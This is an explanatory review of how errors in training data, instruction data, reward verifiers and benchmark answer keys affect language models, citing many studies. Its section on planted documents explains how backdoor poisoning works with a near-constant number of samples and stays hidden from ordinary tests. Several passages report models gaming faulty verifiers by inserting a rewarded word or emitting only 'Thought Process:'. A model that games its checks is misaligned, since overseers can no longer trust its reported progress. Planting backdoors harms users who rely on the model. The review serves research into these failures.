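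In one exception, a single false rule added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem and left the remaining steps correct, and the model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no measured explanation, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule allow it to compete with the correct one.

The main result also held in a test on ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and consistently swapped names in half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models assigned a higher probability to the original version of a new paragraph than to the altered one in only 46% to 49% of cases.

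These findings come from a single-author preprint, mostly about artificial mathematics. Even the models with more than a billion weights are far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov ran most tests of these larger models only twice and trained them on less than half of the available text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Larger models may also be able to detect false rules in ways these models could not. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a(b + c) = ab + c by putting in numbers. For 3 × (2 + 5), the rule gives 11 instead of 21. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding checks to the training text that connected the false solutions to other kinds of problem. The correct solution then ranked above the false one in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with 47% to 51% without the checks. This suggests that a false rule has less influence when its consequences appear in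 the text and conflict with other material, but Krestnikov measured the effect only in pairs.

### False answers in instruction data

Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, trains a model on example requests and answers. Many developers of openly available models took these examples from ChatGPT or GPT-4, including the mistakes. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) built a dataset of true and false answers to measure the effect of different proportions of false answers.

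False answers lowered the models' scores, especially on tests of knowledge. The quality of the data at the start of training mattered more than the number of training steps. Cho found it very hard to restore a model's original performance after training it on false answers. The published paper describes the damage as "verging on irreversible", while the April 2024 preprint of *Unveiling Imitation Learning* says that performance can recover, but not completely.

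According to the same preprint, the models gave false answers even when they had the knowledge to answer correctly. If so, training had changed their usual answers more than their capabilities. The incomplete recovery is harder to interpret. Some of the knowledge may have been lost, or the additional training may have been the wrong way to bring it out, so the failure of this one method to restore performance doesn't establish a limit on it.

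Cho's results are compatible with those of Burns and colleagues, whose students trained on many wrong labels and still outperformed their weak teachers. Burns and colleagues compared each student with its teacher, while Cho compared each model with its own earlier performance.

Cho varied the proportion of false answers, but Krestnikov's later work suggests that the damage also depends on whether those answers follow a common rule.

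### Larger models and popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions resemble Krestnikov's false rules, because many people make the same mistake. When Lin and colleagues tested models of different sizes in 2021, the larger ones repeated more misconceptions, although larger models did better on most other tests.

A small model may avoid a superstition, such as the one about the broken mirror, only because it has not learned it. Krestnikov describes the experiment with one false rule as a controlled form of what Lin and colleagues observed, since in both cases training rewards a model for matching text, not for being right.

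The early finding that larger models were less truthful applies to base models given a plain question. It is a poor guide to assistants trained to answer accurately. A larger model can also learn more about who repeats superstitions and who corrects them, and further training can use that knowledge. The prompt already affected GPT-3's answers, and post-training now reduces common misconceptions.

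### Learning which sources to trust

Krestnikov's wrong solutions carried no sign of where they came from. Most real documents carry some sign of their source, which can help decide between two consistent accounts. Suppose two websites each answer 100 yes-or-no questions that a reader can check elsewhere. The first is right 90 times and the second 50 times. If the first site then answers "yes" to a new question and the second answers "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.9 × 0.5) to (0.1 × 0.5), or nine to one. If the reader doesn't know which site gave which answer, the odds are even.

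In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a language model learns to make this distinction. They trained a model on statements that an invented word, such as "qwe", was another name for a well-known person. Each statement began with one of two tags, which stood for two sources. The training data also included questions and answers about the people behind the invented words. Only the statements with the first tag were consistent with those answers.

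The model then trained on new statements with both tags, without any questions and answers to show which were true. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked it about the new words, it had learned much more from the statements with the reliable tag. For example, a statement with the unreliable tag identified "qwe" as Marie Curie, and the model did not call qwe a scientist.

Ordinary training on the first set of statements made the model's answers change more after later training on statements with a reliable tag than on statements with an unreliable one, although nobody had programmed it to weigh its sources. Allen-Zhu and Li later found that marking useful biographies restores much of the capacity lost to junk data, which is consistent with this result. Neither experiment used real websites, where a source may be reliable on one subject and not on another.

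In these experiments, the model learned which statements helped to predict other text. That is a good substitute for truth only if the other text is mostly true. When websites repeat one another's conspiracy theories, the text of each also helps to predict the text of the others, so a model that read little else on the subject could learn to rely on them in the same way.

Signs of reliability also fail when false text carries them. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models given conflicting documents followed the more formal and better written one. Anyone can write formally, so this tendency favors a careful liar over an honest witness who writes badly. A source can also build a good record on subjects that are easy to check and then be wrong on subjects nobody can check, like the liar in Twenty Questions who saves lies for later.

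Even honest experts can all be wrong about the same thing. A learner that judged sources by their general accuracy would probably have believed Chladni's educated critics over the witnesses of falling stones. Chladni relied on the agreement between the witnesses' accounts, which is a different kind of evidence from their reputation.

### Planted documents

An attacker can plant consistent falsehoods in training data, which researchers call data poisoning. Many studies of data poisoning concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the text, which would make large datasets harder to attack.

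Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents needed for the backdoors they studied hardly changed with the size of the model or dataset. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The largest dataset was about 43 times as big as the smallest, so the same number of documents made up a share about 43 times smaller. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for later training stages.

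A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so no amount of it contradicts the planted documents. The result therefore doesn't extend to every falsehood. Many documents say that Paris is the capital of France, so the number of planted documents naming Copenhagen instead would have to grow with the dataset. A falsehood about an obscure fact needs fewer planted documents. If only three pages mention the year in which a village church burned down, three planted pages with another year are enough to equal them in number.

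The result is also compatible with the limits that Kearns and Li proved, because those limits concern a learner's average error. An attacker who controls one document in a million can barely change that average, but may be able to control what the model does in a situation that arises one time in a million. A backdoor therefore need not reduce a model's general ability, and an attacker who wants to escape notice has good reason to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. The danger is what the model does when someone uses the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal.

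### Models that have read only old text

Old books are a large, naturally occurring source of shared errors. Physics texts from before 1911 treat Newton's theory of gravity as correct, although astronomers already knew that it did not quite fit Mercury's orbit. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind and mentions a recent attempt called Machina Mirabilis.

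*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget everything after a given date, such as 1911, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text instead.

One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing such models on later discoveries and inventions, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they report no results yet. They did test whether talkie could write programs in Python, which appeared six decades after talkie's last training text. Each prompt included a few example programs, and the model had 100 attempts per problem.

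The model solved some problems, each with a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. Results improve slowly with model size but remain far below those of comparable models trained on web text, which includes code.

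For a fairer comparison, they also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages with the same amount of computation. It did better than talkie on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half. The two performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several such models on school science questions. On the easier set, talkie answered 55.8% correctly, while GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web text from before 2020, answered 50.8%. A model can evidently learn a good deal of still-accurate science from old text, but these scores don't show that it can infer science that nobody had yet discovered.

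Factors other than mistaken beliefs may contribute to talkie's remaining deficit. Its training text came from scanned pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many errors. In controlled tests, models trained on raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects in old books both contribute to the gap.

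Later knowledge can also leak in through a modern introduction or a wrong publication date. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues removed modern library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the 54 billion tokens used to train their own model, which has a cutoff of 1913. They then measured how well it predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It did worse on events after 1913, while a modern model's performance varied little with the date of the event. This indicates that the cutoff largely worked, though Luo and colleagues say that removing every leak remains difficult. A model that appeared to rediscover relativity would need especially careful checking, because a single modern footnote could have supplied the idea.

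## Wrong answers used as rewards

In pretraining and instruction tuning, a language model is trained to imitate the answers in its data, including the wrong ones. Many models now also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which they write their own answers and a program scores them against a stored answer. The model never sees the stored answer, so a wrong one affects it only by determining which of its attempts earn a reward.

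### How the training works

Developers mostly use this method for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final result with a stored answer or run code on test cases. This program is called the verifier, and it determines whether an attempt earns a reward. Some developers use a second language model as the verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the steps of a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. One round of training then goes as follows:

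1. The model writes a group of attempts, for example eight. Two of them end in 15 and six in other numbers.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, which is 1 if it ends in 15 and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary), here 0.43. The result is called the advantage. It is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.
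4. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

### How verifiers go wrong

A verifier can mistakenly reward a wrong attempt (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that which mistake is more common depends on what the verifier checks.

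When programs that compare answers by fixed rules make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers, for example because the model wrote 0.5 and the stored answer is 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were right. Test cases for computer programs more often accept wrong answers, because a faulty program can pass every test someone thought to write. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept too many answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

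A wrong stored answer makes the verifier reject correct attempts and accept some incorrect ones. If the stored answer is 12 but the right answer is 15, the verifier rejects every attempt that ends in 15 and accepts every one that ends in 12.

### The threshold at zero

Rad and colleagues worked out how many such mistakes the training can tolerate. They assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. Right attempts then earn a reward at the true-positive rate, and wrong ones at the false-positive rate. The algorithm subtracts the same group average from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged:

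J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

J equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Natarajan and colleagues divide by the same term in their corrected loss. After division by the standard deviation σ, the average advantage of right attempts is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones.

Let w be the share of the model's attempts at a question that are wrong, and η the size of the training steps. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive, for small steps,

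change in w per step = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

The factor w(1 − w) appears twice, once because the algorithm needs both right and wrong attempts to compare, and once because probabilities close to 0 or 1 change slowly. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the wrong attempts gradually disappear. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information about which attempts are right. If it is negative, the wrong attempts gradually replace the right ones.

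Suppose a verifier has 20% false positives and 30% false negatives. It rewards 70% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.5. If the model is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Right attempts receive 0.30 more than that on average, and wrong ones 0.20 less. With a perfect verifier the average would also be 0.40, but right attempts would be 0.60 above it and wrong ones 0.40 below. The verifier's mistakes therefore halve the size of the average update without changing its direction, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps.

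The delay can be longer when the model has nearly mastered a question. At that stage, in the formula, cutting the remaining wrong attempts to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps if the verifier makes false negatives, and about three times as many if it makes none.

To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's decisions at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

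| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the formula predicts, and even a J of −0.1 destroyed nearly all the model's ability. The experiment doesn't establish that noise leaves the end point unchanged when J is positive. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy verifiers were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where those models would have ended up.

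Their analysis also includes a case in which noise lowers the end point. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The push from the rewards weakens as J falls but the penalty stays the same, so the two balance at a point closer to the original model. More training cannot move the model past that point, though a weaker penalty can. Their experiments did not include this penalty.

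A correction like Natarajan and colleagues' also works for rewards if the developer knows the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.6 and −0.4, so right attempts average 1 and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect verifier. Comparing rewards within the group would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it directly to the update. They report results almost as good as with clean rewards.

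### Answers the model never gives

The formula also implies a limit that applies even with a perfect verifier. If the model never answers a question correctly, w is 1 and the change is zero, because the algorithm has no correct attempt to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make a model use its existing ways of reasoning more often but cannot reliably add new ones.

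In practice, a very rare answer is almost as hard to reinforce as one that never occurs. If a model is right 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a correct answer. If it is right once in a million attempts, the chance is about one in 125,000. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore removed every problem that a model failed in all 16 attempts before training.

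The limit is strict only for a single question on its own. A language model gives almost every possible answer some small probability, and it uses the same weights for all questions. Learning to solve easier problems can therefore make the model produce the right answer to a harder one often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Large gains from wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that training a model on only wrong answers could make it much better, although the threshold suggests it should make the model worse. According to Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the reported gains were as high as 24 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and the model scored within 5 points of the same model trained on right answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training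 brings out reasoning the model had learned in pretraining.

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 answers from the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked wrong, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original file listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

They then used a stronger model to list all the valid answers to each problem, checked the supposedly wrong answers against these lists, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on right answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems.

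The model still scored somewhat higher on MATH-500 after training than before. But Zhu and Kang got an equal or better result by rewarding any attempt that put its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was. Most of the remaining gain therefore probably came from the model learning how to present an answer, which it can do even when the stored answers are wrong.

The harm grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five modified algorithms did not help much. With half the answers wrong, all five stayed 3 to 7 points below ordinary training on clean data. One of the five was a correction from Cai and colleagues, which was given the true error rate. It assumes mistakes are equally likely on every question, but here the verifier was always wrong on some questions and always right on others.

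Training on wrong answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. With one attempt per problem it did slightly better than before training, but with several attempts it did up to 6 points worse. Training on clean data widened the range, which is some evidence against a strict reading of the base-model limit, although the original model might have solved the additional problems with more attempts.

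Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors. Their second study used BIRD, a collection of questions in plain English, each paired with a database query that is supposed to answer it. Of 600 examples drawn at random, 372 (62%) contained errors, which the researchers corrected and checked. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion weights, on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. Models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a test set that other researchers had already corrected. With only 600 examples, each error may have mattered more than it would in a larger collection, but the study shows that ordinary human mistakes in training data can lower the scores of even very large models.

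### Wrong answers within the model's reach

A model cannot learn a wrong answer from its rewards if it never gives that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of wrong label. Inactive labels are answers the model never produces, so all its attempts earn zero and it learns nothing from the question. Active labels are answers the model sometimes produces, so training reinforces the error.

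They compared inactive and active labels by training a model with 4 billion weights on 800 mathematics problems. They used strings that the model was very unlikely to write as the inactive labels, and its own wrong answers as the active ones. They also tested a method for correcting the labels. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with correction | Active | Active, with correction |
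|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The model ended up worse than it had started only when 90% of the labels were active. When 30% to 70% of the labels were wrong, active and inactive labels led to similar scores in mathematics, but active labels did clearly more harm on three tests in other subjects. At 50%, the average on those tests was 49.1 with active labels and 57.2 with inactive ones.

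Inactive labels may harm learning as well as waste questions. The model scored 44.5 when trained on 720 correctly labelled problems and 80 with inactive labels. In a larger run with 2,000 of each, it scored only 40.5.

Random numbers are another difficult case for the distinction. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000 as stored answers, the model ended up 7 to 28 points below its starting level, although it would seldom have given those numbers. One possible reason is that training strongly reinforced whatever led to a lucky match. If only one attempt in a group of 16 earns a reward, its advantage is about +3.9, the largest possible in a group of that size.

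The method of correction relies on a pattern that Yang and colleagues observed early in training. The model's most common answer became right more and more often, at first almost as quickly on mislabelled questions as on correctly labelled ones. What it learned from the good labels helped with the bad ones. In a simplified analysis, the right answer keeps gaining on a mislabelled question as long as the share of wrong labels is below

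γG꜀ / (γG꜀ + Gₙ),

where G꜀ and Gₙ are the strengths of the push from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning carries over between questions. If both pushes are equally strong and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The analysis also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label.

Yang and colleagues' program replaces a label with the model's most common answer if the share of attempts giving that answer has been rising and the same answer has been the most common one over the course of training. In a run with half the labels wrong, more than 90% of the answers chosen this way were right.

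This is a vote among the model's own attempts, so it fails where the model's most common answer is wrong. The existing labels were useful even though half of them were wrong. A method that ignored them and rewarded agreement with the majority scored 36.9, compared with 41.9 for correction with active labels. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding agreement can also make a model collapse. One of their models improved at first, but after about 500 steps it converged on a single output, which guaranteed agreement.

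### Differences between models and subjects

Rahman and colleagues replaced different shares of the right answers with each model's own most frequent wrong answer. This makes the labels active, meaning that the model is rewarded for a wrong answer it often gives. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With up to 30% wrong labels, most results stayed close to those with clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong labels. Once wrong labels reached 50%, performance deteriorated for Llama models in mathematics and science and for Qwen models on graph puzzles.

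Despite the apparent contradiction, this may be consistent with Zhu and Kang, who found no safe level of error with a Qwen model. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% error would count as staying close to clean data, and a model can keep most of its gains while scoring well below one trained on right answers. Rahman and colleagues also used different problems, choosing only ones that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the right answer was always attainable.

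Rahman and colleagues trace the differences between models to pretraining. The Qwen models had been trained on much more mathematics. On mathematics problems, Llama earned rewards for wrong labels almost as readily as for right ones, and its written reasoning often did not support its final answer. To test this explanation, they trained a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out. The model then learned well even with 70% wrong labels, whereas a standard version had made no progress. Training on the written-out reasoning alone was not enough. The standard model's failure at 70% was therefore due to the limits of its earlier training.

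### Why the same error rate can have different effects

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion than Zhu and Kang. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to write short Python programs, and for each group of attempts they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. When that probability was 20%, the final score was within 1 point of the score from training without errors, and at 30% it was within about 2 points, though the statistical uncertainty allows for somewhat larger losses. At 40% and above, the score fell substantially.

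They drew the errors afresh each time a problem came up, so no problem was permanently assigned wrong rewards. Reversing all the rewards in a group exactly reverses the advantages. At an error rate of 30%, the model is therefore pushed the right way 70% of the time and the wrong way 30% of the time, which on average leaves 40% of the original push, in the right direction, on every problem.

Gupta and Joshi argue that differences in the type of error explain most of the conflicting results. The difference between these two studies also makes sense if one calculates J separately for each question, though this is an inference from the studies together and none of them reports it.

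Suppose again that the right answer is 15 and the stored answer is 12. Right attempts never earn a reward, so the true-positive rate is zero and J cannot be positive. If the model never answers 12, J is zero and the label is inactive. If 40% of its wrong attempts give 12, J is −0.4 and the label is active. As training makes 12 more common among the wrong attempts, J moves towards −1.

Suppose a fifth of the questions have an active label like this one, and the verifier makes no mistakes on the others. The average J is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.72, far above the threshold. But on a fifth of the questions, training pushes the model away from the right answer, and another pass through the data pushes it further. The average doesn't show this, just as it didn't in Angluin and Laird's example of an item whose label is wrong more than half the time. By contrast, in Plesner and colleagues' experiment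 with 20% errors, J was 0.6 on every question.

A negative J on some questions doesn't determine how well a model will do on new ones, because learning carries over between questions. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

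J also doesn't capture everything about random errors. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of single attempts instead of whole groups, reversing only 10% of them lowered the best score by about 4 points, though they ran each setting only once or twice. A direct test of the inference would use the same wrong answers at the same rate and vary only whether they stay attached to the same questions.

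### Errors a model learns to exploit

False positives can be especially harmful when they depend on something the model can control. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple arithmetic, in which the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because the model could get every reward just by including the word. When the word was accepted only half the time, the model did not adopt the trick, because correct answers brought more reward.

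A low error rate at the start offers little protection against this. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 2% of its attempts, and in another 10% gives a wrong answer containing a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier rewards every right answer and about 10% of the wrong ones, so J is about 0.9. But the wrong answers with the phrase earn the same reward as right answers and are five times as common. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer always earn the reward, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. The false-positive rate then rises towards 100% as the model changes, although the verifier stays the same.

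Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a language model judged responses during training and tended to accept those that opened like a typical piece of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions under which rewards rise while correctness falls. They also proved that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, so a developer who watches only the rewards may see steady progress while the model gets worse. They propose auditing some of the attempts with a trusted check and correcting the training based on what the audits find. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only part of the attempts reduced the accepted errors and increased the share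 of right answers. The method is guaranteed to work only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's rewards for errors.

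## What deployed models show

The experiments on pretraining text, instruction data and rewards varied one factor at a time and measured the effect. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, which have gone through every stage of training on data that their developers mostly keep private. Observing such a model can show that an outcome is possible, but it rarely shows what caused it.

Some language models can solve mathematics problems that almost none of the people who wrote their training text can solve, so errors in that text do not always hold a system to the level of its writers.

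### Research-level mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, two of which Epoch has published. In Epoch's version of the test, a model can reason at length and run Python programs before it submits an answer, which a program checks.

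OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Language models are first trained on text by millions of people, almost none of whom could solve any of these problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see part of it, which is a reason for caution. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that were unpublished at the time, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, so there is no sign that access helped it. Access can't explain most of Astra's score either, unless OpenAI has since gained access to more problems. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems in June 2026, leaving at least 13 of the held-back ones,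 and Astra missed only one problem in total.

Open problems are better evidence, because nobody has a solution that could leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, selected 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026. He chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models each attempted all 68 problems once, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computation per attempt. They had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access. Epoch accepted only solutions written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

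A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It succeeded every time on two of the five problems and only sometimes on the other three. By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which released over 700 proofs that month.

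A score of two in 68 may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Company announcements can overstate what a model can do by leaving out failures. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems but did not disclose how many.

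Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so a mathematician still has to confirm that it does (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing library and generated the other 18 with AI. Bloom reviewed those 18.

### How much of the credit belongs to the text

These results refute the claim that a model trained on error-filled text can never outperform the people who wrote it. They don't show that the text was enough by itself, because OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research without separating their contributions.

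Filtering probably makes the training text much better than a random sample of the web. A Meta spokesperson quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) said the company's protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". Developers also pay specialists to write worked solutions for models to imitate.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may also have corrected errors that models learned in pretraining. A model that learned mathematics from bad textbooks might still do well after receiving millions of accurate rewards.

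Checking also helps while the model works. In the Erdős test, a model could run Lean on its drafts and discard the failures. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof. The model then has a better than 99% chance of finding one within 500 tries, and Lean will identify it. Without Lean, the valid proof would be one of 500 plausible-looking drafts. The result therefore reflects the model and a trusted checker together, and most subjects have nothing comparable to Lean.

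The results also do not show that the errors were harmless. The same model might have learned faster, or ended up better, with cleaner text. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in the errors in their training text, as in the much smaller controlled experiments.

### Tests with wrong answers

Errors in a test can also make a model seem to have reached a ceiling. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong for ten of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90. If several models stop near 90, developers may suspect the training data, but a model that already answers every question correctly could only score higher by learning to reproduce the key's mistakes. A score of 95 would be a bad sign, because it would require at least five wrong answers that match the key. The model might have seen the key in its training data.

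Faulty answer keys also hide differences between strong systems. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong and the errors fall on questions at random, a model that can answer 20% of the questions loses two points on average, while a perfect model loses ten.

The FrontierMath benchmark contained errors even though expert mathematicians had written and checked it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a fault in how it graded one Tier 4 problem. After regrading, five versions of OpenAI's models got credit for it. Another problem had an error in the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Systems that had learned partly from faulty text thus helped find mistakes in a benchmark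 written by experts.

The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 errors had prevented right answers from getting credit, a perfect system would have scored at most 62% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4.

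OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which models repair real software. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Since those tasks make up 16% of the whole set, a programmer who wrote correct code for every task but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which could help them pass an unfair test that accepts only one particular solution.

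### Chatbots and false news

Models do less well on current events, where no program can check the answer. In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories. Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread these stories since December 2025. They asked two questions in English about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

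NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots did this about three quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they covered. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

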